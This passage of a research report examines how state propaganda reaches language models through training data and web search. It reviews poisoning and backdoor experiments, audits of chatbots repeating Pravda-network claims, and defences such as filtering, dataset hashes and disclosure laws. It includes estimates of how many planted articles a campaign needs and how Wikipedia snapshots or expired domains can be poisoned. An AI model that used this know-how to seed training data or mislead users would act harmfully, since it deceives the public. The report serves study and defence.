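The experiments look more alike in tokens than in documents, partly because the planted documents in the backdoor experiment were long.

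| Experiment | What changed | Planted text | Competing text on the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, 0.42 million tokens | Almost none |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences in simple comparisons | About 1 million tokens per comparison | Probably some, but not measured |
| Slocum and colleagues | Agreement with a false claim | Usually 2,000 to 10,000 documents, 1 to 5 million tokens | From none to a great deal, depending on the claim |
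| Waight and colleagues | Friendliness to China's government | 6,400 examples, at most 3.3 million tokens | Very little in Chinese |

Only the first two rows come from models trained from scratch. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues tested smaller amounts of this kind of text, so their figures are not minimums. The table therefore can't provide a general threshold for how much text changes a model.

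The number of articles a campaign needs depends on whether the effect comes from the number of planted tokens or from their share of the training text. In the comparison experiment, each claim had about a million planted tokens out of 100 billion. If the number matters, about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens would have the same effect in any model. If the share matters, the largest Olmo 3 model, which trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, would need about 110,000 such articles. A network that publishes millions of articles a year could supply either amount, provided that enough of them remain after filtering and duplicate removal, but a small organisation could manage only the 2,000.

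No published experiment has settled this for political claims. Souly and colleagues varied the number and proportion of poisoned documents separately, but only for backdoors. The missing experiment would train a large model from scratch twice, once with a realistic campaign in its data and once without. The campaign's articles would enter the data over several years of web crawls, compete with independent writing, and pass through the usual filters. Both models would then receive the same full post-training before anyone asked them about the subject.

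At the estimated training cost of the largest Olmo 3 model, one such pair of models would cost about $5.5 million, and three pairs about $16.5 million. A cheaper design would test many obscure subjects at once. Researchers could plant text about half of the subjects in one model's training data and text about the other half in the second's, so that each model served as a comparison for the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which developers insert harmless backdoors during their own large training runs and check which ones still work at the end.

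## Tests of chatbots in public use

Anyone can question a commercial chatbot and study its answers without access to its training data. Researchers have used such tests to look for the influence of state media in dozens of languages and to count how often chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods. Chatbots did so in about one in three answers in one 2025 count and about one in twenty in another.

### The same question in Chinese and English

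When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its answers changed most in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China's government should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the researchers put 261 questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in both languages. Seventy were about China, and the rest were the same kinds of question about other countries, such as whether a leader was a dictator or a parliament was a "rubber stamp".

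Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, then compared the two answers to each question and picked the one more favourable to its subject. They did not know which language each answer came from, because the researchers had translated one so that both were in the same language. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time. For the other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

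The 52.8% figure averages questions on which most assistants preferred the Chinese answer with questions on which most preferred the English one. Some of the comparison questions were not neutral, since they were about Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un.

A larger test used 828 questions and an AI model as the judge, and its results differed by country. The Chinese answers showed no clear preference for or against the American and British governments. For Russia and North Korea, the judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time.

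| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's more capable model had the wider gap, so the problem showed no sign of disappearing as models improved. The judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, might have had biases of their own, but using a sample of human judgements to correct for this hardly changed the results.

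Few people ask a chatbot whether the Politburo is a rubber stamp, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models' answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

In a sample of 98 of the ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, often a school essay or a work document, while 29 wanted an answer or an opinion. Slanted text can therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, under the user's name.

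### Thirty-seven countries

China might be a special case, so the researchers extended the test to 37 other countries. They chose countries, such as Denmark, Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This rule left out languages that many states share, such as Spanish and Arabic, because no single government controls most of the news in them.

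In early 2025, researchers put about 134 questions on each country to four models, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourable to that country the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with the English answers. The six countries studied that fell in the index's worst category were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the two GPT models were, if anything, less favourable in the national language.

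The paper appeared in July 2026, after almost a year and a half in review. By then the companies had retired most of the models tested, so the researchers ran the tests again. Their summary of the work in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time.

The rerun differed from the original in some ways. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the page that presents the new results, a panel of six AI models judged most of the answers, and the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused about a third of the questions, so its results cover only the rest. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, too few to make much difference. The new graph shows 38 countries because it adds China, using data from the separate Chinese test.

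### What else could explain the gap?

The Chinese answers were no more favorable to the United States and Britain than the English answers. This is evidence against the possibility that Chinese web text is simply more positive than English text, whatever the subject.

National pride is harder to rule out. People may write warmly about their own country without any help from the state, and the Chinese test alone can't separate the effect of their writing from that of the government's. The 37-country test is more useful here because Danes and Finns are presumably proud of their countries, yet the models did not favour Denmark in Danish or Finland in Finnish. Pride also doesn't explain why the Chinese answers were more favourable to North Korea.

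A government that controls the press usually frightens ordinary writers too. If people in Turkmenistan avoid criticising their president online, text in Turkmen will be favourable to him even when officials didn't write it. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control of the media, so this fits their argument. It matters more to a developer who hopes to solve the problem by deleting state media from the training data, because that would not restore the missing criticism.

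The gap could also arise because foreigners, many of them critics of Turkmenistan's government, write most of the English text about the country. To check this, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then Chinese for about 30% of the questions. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. These comparisons show that answers differ between languages, but not which answers are more accurate.

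Translation could distort the results too, if it made a text sound more flattering. The AI judges saw each pair of answers twice, once entirely in English and once entirely in the national language. Let g be the true gap and d the amount that translation adds to a text's apparent favourability. When the pair is in English, the national-language answer is the translated one and the judge sees a gap of g + d. When the pair is in the national language, the English answer gets the benefit and the gap is g − d. The average is

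[(g + d) + (g − d)] / 2 = g.

This works only if translation distorts equally in both directions, which is less certain for Turkmen than for Danish. The questions also had to be translated, and a word for "autocrat" may sound milder in one language than in another. To test for this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries favoured China somewhat.

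Post-training is the most serious alternative explanation. Developers probably do much more of it in English than in Tajik. They might train a model to mention human rights abuses when it discusses a repressive government, and the effect might carry over only weakly to smaller languages. English answers would then be harsher about the countries with the least press freedom, even if the training data contained no state media. Switching the comparison to Spanish or Chinese would not rule this out, because developers also do a good deal of post-training in those languages.

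Every copy of the model in the Llama 2 experiment received the same post-training, so the experiment shows that scripted news can cause such a gap. It does not show how much of the gap in GPT-5.5 comes from scripted news. Chatbots from several companies gave similar results, which makes one company's policy an unlikely cause, but the companies use broadly similar methods, and those could also contribute to the gap.

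Other comparisons show that developers' choices strongly affect chatbots' answers. For 99% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave an answer more favourable to China than GPT-4o did. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models built on the same base model but later trained for different language communities. They questioned the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten Russian wartime narratives, including the denial of atrocities at Bucha. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted these narratives least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected them most firmly. Since the models shared a base, the differences must have come from the later training.

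Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone and that state control of the media best explains the results together. They seem right that state media contribute to the gap, but their evidence does not show how much of the gap would remain if developers removed state media from the training data.

### One in three, or one in twenty?

The dispute over Russian material is about false claims rather than general favourability. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network in a third of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in a Harvard journal.

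| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416, with eight runs of each question per chatbot |
| False claim repeated with a warning | Counted as misinformation | Counted only if the chatbot confirmed the claim |
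| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The wording of the questions probably accounts for most of the gap. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each claim as a neutral user would, then as a user who assumed it was true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. One of the questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no, which makes the claim much easier to reject.

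NewsGuard's article reports that 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but it does not break this total down by the three wordings. Neutral questions produced 150 of the answers, and all 151 repetitions could have come from the other 300. The total therefore does not show how often a person asking a neutral question would have been misled.

Scoring explains a smaller part of the difference. In a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard counted falsehoods repeated with a disclaimer separately from those stated outright. *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that 152 of the 570 answers stated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. Including those 29 raises the share of answers containing a falsehood from 26.7% to 31.8%.

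A similar adjustment also changes the Harvard figures only slightly. Alyukov and colleagues found ten answers that linked to a Pravda site and described "conflicting reports", and ten more that called the claim unverified. Adding these twenty to the 21 answers that supported a falsehood brings the total to 9.9% of answers. There may have been other hedged answers without a Pravda link, but about a hundred would be needed to reach NewsGuard's figure.

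The choice of claims also affected the results. Three of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were about claims that major news organisations had already debunked, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no chatbot cited a Pravda site in reply. Excluding them raises the share of answers with a Pravda link from 8.2% to 10.6%, close to NewsGuard's 12.4%. The two audits therefore found roughly similar rates of linking to the network when someone asks about its stories, and their results differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed those stories.

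The audits may disagree partly because they were done at different times. Both included a question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim from a staged video that the Pravda sites were spreading in February 2025. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated it as fact. By late April, a chatbot that searched the web could also find NewsGuard's own article debunking it. In a quick test in November, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney tried the effigy and Truth Social questions again, and UTS (2025) reported that ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed the claims and linked to fact-checkers. It is plausible that chatbots are most vulnerable to a false story in its first days.

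The Harvard study's 416 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 52 combinations of four chatbots and 13 questions. Five of those combinations produced all 34 answers with a Pravda link, 28 from Microsoft's Copilot and six from Grok-2. A different set of 13 questions could easily have doubled the number of answers with a Pravda link or brought it close to zero.

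Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or answered "yes" with no basis. Counting links to a propaganda network is therefore a poor way to measure how often a chatbot supports false claims.

Neither audit started from a sample of questions that real people had asked. NewsGuard's 33% is best read as the result of a stress test, and the 5% as that of a milder one.

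### Are data voids a rival explanation?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results reflect data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to a wide range of questions. Instead, the links appeared only for narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Few reputable outlets had written about that claim, so chatbots searching for it found the network's articles.

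The researchers' description of what happened is convincing, but data voids and deliberate seeding can occur together. Seeding takes the fewest pages on obscure subjects, so a successful campaign should show up there first. The researchers point out that the Pravda sites copy everything from pro-Kremlin sources and don't seem to aim at neglected subjects, which is evidence against careful targeting. But a network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will still fill many data voids.

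They also wrote five of their questions to match claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. This was a sensible way to test the idea, but it made the chatbots much more likely to link to the network when answering those questions, since there was little else to link to.

The paywalls and crawler blocks that skew training data can also keep chatbots that search the web from using good coverage of a subject, even when there is plenty of it. According to *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, chatbots often send users to state media because those sites are free to read.

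### What later tests found

The figures have varied just as widely since then, mostly because researchers chose different questions. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that assesses news sites, deliberately looked for data voids, which are topics that lack reliable coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These percentages show how bad the problem gets on such topics, and they include claims that were disputed but not necessarily false.

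Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about 17% of the answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. The failure rate is about 17% if only the first group counts as failures, and about 48% if the second group does too.

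Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a much larger audit, which they published in December in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is promoting, and less still when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small samples. However, small samples alone would make the results noisy, and the choice of hard questions contributed at least as much to the high figures.

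It is also hard to tell whether chatbots are improving. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims, which includes answers that neither repeated nor corrected the claim. The March figure of 33% left those answers out and would have been 51.8% with them. If the two sets of claims were equally hard, the improvement was much larger than a fall from 33% to 24%. Progress can also reverse. In the May audit, Claude gave false information in reply to 3 of 45 prompts and never cited the network, but NewsGuard found in 2026 that it had become worse at handling Russian claims.

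Almost all of these tests report results for English or do not compare languages. A chatbot that does well in English might do badly in Slovak or Serbian. The Pravda network also publishes in those languages, and fact-checkers have published less in them.

### Learned in training or looked up?

Many accounts of NewsGuard's audit treated it as proof that Russia had corrupted the models' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes this claim in its headline. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, cites the one-third figure in explaining why the model's developers filter Russian text out of its training data. NewsGuard encouraged the confusion by first saying that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data" and later describing the danger as the saturation of training data.

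A chatbot that links to a page has almost always just looked it up. Without a search, the model would have to reproduce the address from memory or make one up. According to FDD, the models in current products send a query to a search tool, such as Brave for Claude or Google's index for Gemini, and present the results as clickable citations.

In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. Two weeks is far too short for a company to collect a new web crawl, train a model on it and release the result. NewsGuard's examples are therefore good evidence that the network had reached the search results chatbots use, but they provide very little evidence about pretraining.

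Waight and colleagues tested fixed versions of the models that do not search the web on their own, so the differences between languages must come from pretraining or post-training. Alyukov and colleagues left web search on and let each chatbot decide whether to use it, as most users do. That was reasonable for measuring what the public sees, but it meant that their test could neither detect successful grooming of the training data nor rule it out.

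A tester can separate the effects of training data from those of web search by asking the same model the same questions with search switched on and off. It would also help to include similar invented claims that nobody has published, since a model may agree with a leading question about something it has never encountered. Suppose, for illustration, that the model repeats the claims at the following rates.

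| Claims | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the campaign | 8% | 30% |
| Invented by the tester | 6% | 7% |

With search off, the campaign's claims score only 2 percentage points higher than invented ones, so training on the campaign's text could explain at most 2 points. Switching search on adds 22 points for the published claims and 1 point for the invented ones, so retrieval accounts for about 21 points. An audit that reported only the 30% figure would not have separated the effect of retrieval from that of training.

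The comparison with search off can detect seeding only if the campaign published its claims well before the model's training data ended. The test also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. To do that, researchers need a base model that has had no post-training, and companies seldom release one for their best chatbots.

### Who put the text there?

Even a well-designed test of a chatbot's answers cannot show who placed a text online or why. An answer in Vietnamese that flatters the government may draw on text scripted by a ministry, published by an editor who wanted to avoid trouble, or written by a citizen who believed it.

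A chatbot's answer is easier to trace if it includes a link, but investigators still have to find out who runs the linked site. According to NewsGuard, the French agency VIGINUM identified the administrator of the Pravda network as TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose owner used to work for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed government there.

The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs a separate network of fake news sites. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard presents its audit as confirmation of this, but Dougan was speaking about his own methods and has an interest in sounding effective. He has also claimed, as UTS notes, that his sites "infected" about 35% of the world's AI, but it is unclear what that figure means. Alyukov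 and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, and these campaigns can quote figures from an alarming audit to support their claims.

These tests are least useful for detecting covert sponsorship. If a chatbot summarises an accurate newspaper article that a foreign ministry secretly paid for, an auditor looking for false claims would pass the answer, and the link would lead to the newspaper rather than the ministry.

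## Recording and checking where training text comes from

Developers can try to keep state-directed text out of a model's training data, or at least record where each text came from. Most methods check who hosted or published a text. If a state secretly paid for the text and nobody has disclosed the payment, none of them will detect the state's involvement.

### Lists of state-run websites

The simplest filter is a list of state media web addresses, which a developer uses to delete every page from those sites before training. The list Li and colleagues compiled for their audit covers 640 outlets in 173 countries and would serve this purpose. In English, the filter would remove very little text, because controlled outlets supplied only about 0.18% of the pages in mid-2025.

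A list of sites works against a government that publishes under its own name. It also works against a network such as Pravda once investigators have identified its sites, at least until the operator registers new ones. But it misses text that other sites have copied. Only 12% of the matching pages that Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news domains.

Lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues recorded the addresses that outlets use now, so their search may have missed pages that an outlet published at an earlier address. FineWeb contains crawls going back to 2013, and a developer who filtered it with a current list would miss the same pages.

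### Matching known texts

A developer can find copies of state texts on other sites by comparing every page with a collection of known ones, as Waight and colleagues did. This would catch the ministry's dam article in a regional newspaper if the developer had the ministry's version.

The original texts are hard to obtain. Waight and colleagues could search for scripted articles only because several of them had already traced Chinese newspaper stories to government scripts. CheckFirst, with help from DFRLab, maintains a database of Pravda network articles that a developer could use in the same way. Neither collection would help identify a sincere article that a ministry paid for but did not script.

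The method fails on text that has been rewritten or translated, as does the removal of duplicates. To catch the Pravda network's output, a developer would need its articles in every language it publishes in.

The filter would also delete some pages that criticise the government. Waight and colleagues mention that news outlets outside China sometimes quote scripted articles directly. An article that quotes a long passage from a speech in order to criticise it could score as high as one that reprints the passage with approval. For the political keyword with the highest match rate, deleting every matching page would remove almost a quarter of the pages. Cutting only the matching passages would keep the criticism but remove the words it refers to.

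DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering them before training. It thinks small developers need this most, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to check it rigorously. Filtering seems sensible for sites like Pravda's, where almost everything is copied propaganda. The case for deleting every page that resembles Chinese official wording is weaker, since nobody has trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one to see how much the answers change.

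### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, has filtered state propaganda out of the training data for a language model. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages, including Russian. Its developers believe they were the first to filter training data in this way.

The developers first used lists of web addresses to remove text in every language. The lists included Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. When the developers examined what was left, they still found Russian text with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian messages.

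The developers then filtered the Russian text by subject. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. This grouped the documents into 200 clusters. The developers deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. The final collection still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian.

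The developers say they block the sanctioned sites to meet a legal obligation, rather than as an editorial choice. The EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022. Training a model on an article may not count as distributing it, but a European company has good reason to be cautious.

They justify the subject filter by pointing to Russian censorship. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and another law suppresses favourable discussion of LGBT people. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore show what people can safely write. A model trained on them could present the views on those pages as what most Russians think.

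This is a good reason to be suspicious of the text, but the filter does not separate state propaganda from writing that opposes it. Exiled Russian journalists also write about the war in Russian, and their articles probably fell into the same clusters. If a collection has 6,000 state pages and 2,000 independent pages about the war, and the filter deletes 90% of each, 600 state pages and 200 independent pages remain, so the state's share is still 75%.

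The filter removes most of the Russian pages, so the model has to learn about the war more from pages in Ukrainian, Polish, English and other languages. Some of what it learns there should carry over into its Russian answers. The developers argue that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. This is less convincing for Hungarian, Serbian and Turkish, because Li and colleagues classify all the state media pages they found from Hungary and Serbia, and nearly all those from Turkey, as controlled.

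Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. The developers did not test the model for political bias, partly because suitable tests do not exist in most of its languages. They also did not train a second model without the filter, which would have been very expensive. They acknowledge that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, and that deleting pages may have removed social and cultural nuance. Training two much smaller models, one with the filter and one without, would be a far cheaper first test.

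### Fingerprints of datasets

A developer can also use a cryptographic hash to check whether someone has changed a text since it entered a dataset. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) proposed fingerprints as a defence for large datasets collected from the web. It dealt mainly with image collections such as LAION-400M, which contain web addresses and captions but not the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures later, when some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one of those domains can replace its pictures. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different pictures. They calculated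 that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M.

With fingerprints, the compiler calculates hash(x) for each original file x and publishes it beside the address. A developer who later downloads x′ keeps it only if

hash(x′) = hash(x).

Two older collections of face photographs already included such fingerprints, but most of the popular download programs didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted the fingerprints. The researchers also gave the most widely used download program an option to check them.

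The check throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one of the datasets in 2018, 2.9 million were still online by 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same fingerprint. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, though many had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. The check would probably do no better on web pages, whose menus and advertisements change constantly.

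Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because it distributes the copies it made when it visited each page. A fingerprint can confirm that nobody has altered a copy since then, but not that the page was trustworthy in the first place. If the ministry's dam article was online before the crawler arrived, the fingerprint would still match. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that protecting a general web crawl is harder, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

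Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that it publishes a full copy of its articles twice a month on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when the copying program would reach an article to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert a false claim just before then, and the published copy would keep it even if editors soon removed it from the site. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

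Wikipedia could reduce this risk by waiting before it releases each copy and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This would help much more against obvious vandalism than against a plausible sentence with a link to a Pravda site, since such a sentence might survive for years.

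Government agencies have since adopted much of this advice. In May 2025, agencies from the United States and three allied countries recommended that compilers publish fingerprints and that developers check them (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). They also recommended a signed database that records every change to the data. They repeated that ordinary web crawls have no original version, and advised organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it until there are better safeguards.

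They also suggested a consensus test, in which a developer trusts content only if it appears on many different websites. This hinders an attacker who controls a few sites. But it could make matters worse when a government sends the same script to every newspaper in the country, because the scripted articles would pass the test and an independent reporter's exclusive would fail it.

Other researchers are trying to find ways to prove what a developer did with the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could show that it had trained a model on a dataset an authority had approved, while keeping the dataset's contents private. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also aims to prove that particular data was not part of the training. A developer could use such a proof to show outsiders that it had left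 out RT's articles, for example.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that cryptographic methods depend on exact wording, so two articles that differ by a few words have different fingerprints even if they mean the same thing. A company could prove that it had not used the ministry's article even though it had trained on a newspaper's lightly edited version of it.

### Would signatures have exposed *Encounter*?

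Content credentials attach signed information about a file's origin to the file. The publisher uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the file along with details of who made it and how they edited it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The NSA and its partners recommend using content credentials to track where training data came from, but warn that the credentials do not show whether the content is true.

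Content credentials do not show who paid for a text. If they had existed in the 1950s, every issue of *Encounter* would have carried a valid signature from its publisher. A subscriber who checked it would have confirmed that the magazine was genuine, but the record would not have shown that the CIA funded it.

Adding a field for the source of funding would not have solved the problem. Irving Kristol could have listed the Farfield Foundation, the magazine's apparent patron, in good faith. The field would have been accurate only if someone who knew of the CIA's role had filled it in honestly.

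Credentials would be more useful against forgery. If Egypt had routinely signed its official documents, the oil companies that saw the leaflet the British forged in 1956 could have noticed that it was unsigned. *The Penkovskiy Papers* would have been harder to catch, because Doubleday could have honestly signed the book as its publisher, and readers could not expect a signature from the supposed author, who was dead. *The China Quarterly* could likewise have signed the articles that government officials wrote under invented names.

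A newspaper that publishes the ministry's article online under a staff reporter's name could sign it like any other story. Even if the ministry had signed its own version, the newspaper could paste the text into a new page without the signature, so a missing credential proves very little. A developer who accepted only signed text would also have to discard most of the web, and a national news agency could probably meet the requirement sooner than a small independent site.

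### Source labels and tracing tools

Developers can record a document's source in the training text by putting its web address at the start. The model then learns to associate different addresses with different kinds of writing. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one with a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt also made harmful answers less likely.

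That experiment did not test propaganda, but the disputed river example shows how labels might help. In that example, 6,000 government pages claim the river and 2,000 newspaper pages reject the claim. Without labels, an ideal model would give the government's answer 75% of the time. With source labels, it would learn which answer each type of source gives, and the developer could instruct it to answer as a newspaper would.

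Now suppose the government has secretly paid for 500 of the 2,000 newspaper pages. A model that answered as a newspaper would then give the government's answer 25% of the time. The label corrects for text the government publishes openly but not for text it has secretly placed in newspapers.

It's also uncertain how much real models would use the labels when judging a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing false documents to well-known institutions did not change how well a model learned the claims. They did not use a consistent label throughout pretraining, which might have a stronger effect.

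Tracing tools work from an answer back to the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a few seconds to search the training data of its Olmo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. If an answer repeats a state news agency's phrase, a user could find pages in the training data that contain it. But a match does not prove that those pages caused the answer, and the tool cannot find a page whose claims the model has paraphrased.

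Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For a model with parameters θ, let f be a score for the answer and L(z, θ) the model's loss on document z. The estimated effect of giving z more weight is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as each parameter varies, and H is a table of second derivatives describing how the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. The formula gives a large value when training on z would move the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximation of the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

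A slant in favour of a government may come from thousands of articles that each have a tiny effect, so the document at the top of the list might explain very little. The trace also ends at a web page, whose real sponsor may still be unknown. These tools would be most useful after a secret sponsor has been exposed. For example, if a journalist revealed that a newspaper had taken the ministry's money for ten years, a developer who had kept the model's training data could look for answers that depended on that newspaper.

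### What the law requires developers to disclose

Outsiders cannot check most companies' training data, so they depend on what the companies publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

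Few developers published summaries at first. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary available by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released updated models by then. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, but it can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

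The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to name the large public datasets they used for training. For web pages they collected themselves, they must describe their crawlers and the period of collection, and list the domain names that make up the top 10% by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names. Companies do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they need only report which of three very broad ranges the total amount of text falls in. The mandatory sections do not cover documents that a chatbot looks up when it answers a question.

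A site with 40,000 pages in a crawl, such as Pravda's main English one, would probably appear on such a list because most websites are much smaller. But the list need not include the number of pages from each site or their topics, so a researcher could not use it to calculate a topic share. It also would not reveal that a ministry had secretly paid a newspaper, because the newspaper would appear under its own name.

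The names of public datasets may be more useful. If a company says it trained on FineWeb, researchers can search FineWeb themselves, as Li and colleagues did. They would still not know which pages the company filtered out.

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, the collection period, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The law does not require a list of domain names, so the summaries are likely to reveal even less about state media than the European form does.

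Neither law requires anyone to find out who paid for a text. The American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 comes closer, because it generally requires people who distribute material in the United States on behalf of a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and put a conspicuous statement on the material naming that government. The statement is useful when someone complies, but a covert sponsor has a strong reason not to comply.

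Text cleaning may remove even an accurate label before training. Tilde's developers removed lines that recurred across documents, including standard text at the beginning or end of a page. Such filtering would likely delete a legal notice repeated word for word on thousands of articles. Developers could preserve the notice by recording it separately before they clean the text.

The meaning of a label also depends on the government that defines it. Russia applies its "foreign agent" label to critics, including the exiled news site Meduza, and has required them to display it on their articles. A developer who deleted every page with that label would remove some of the best independent reporting in Russian.

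### Who decides what to remove?

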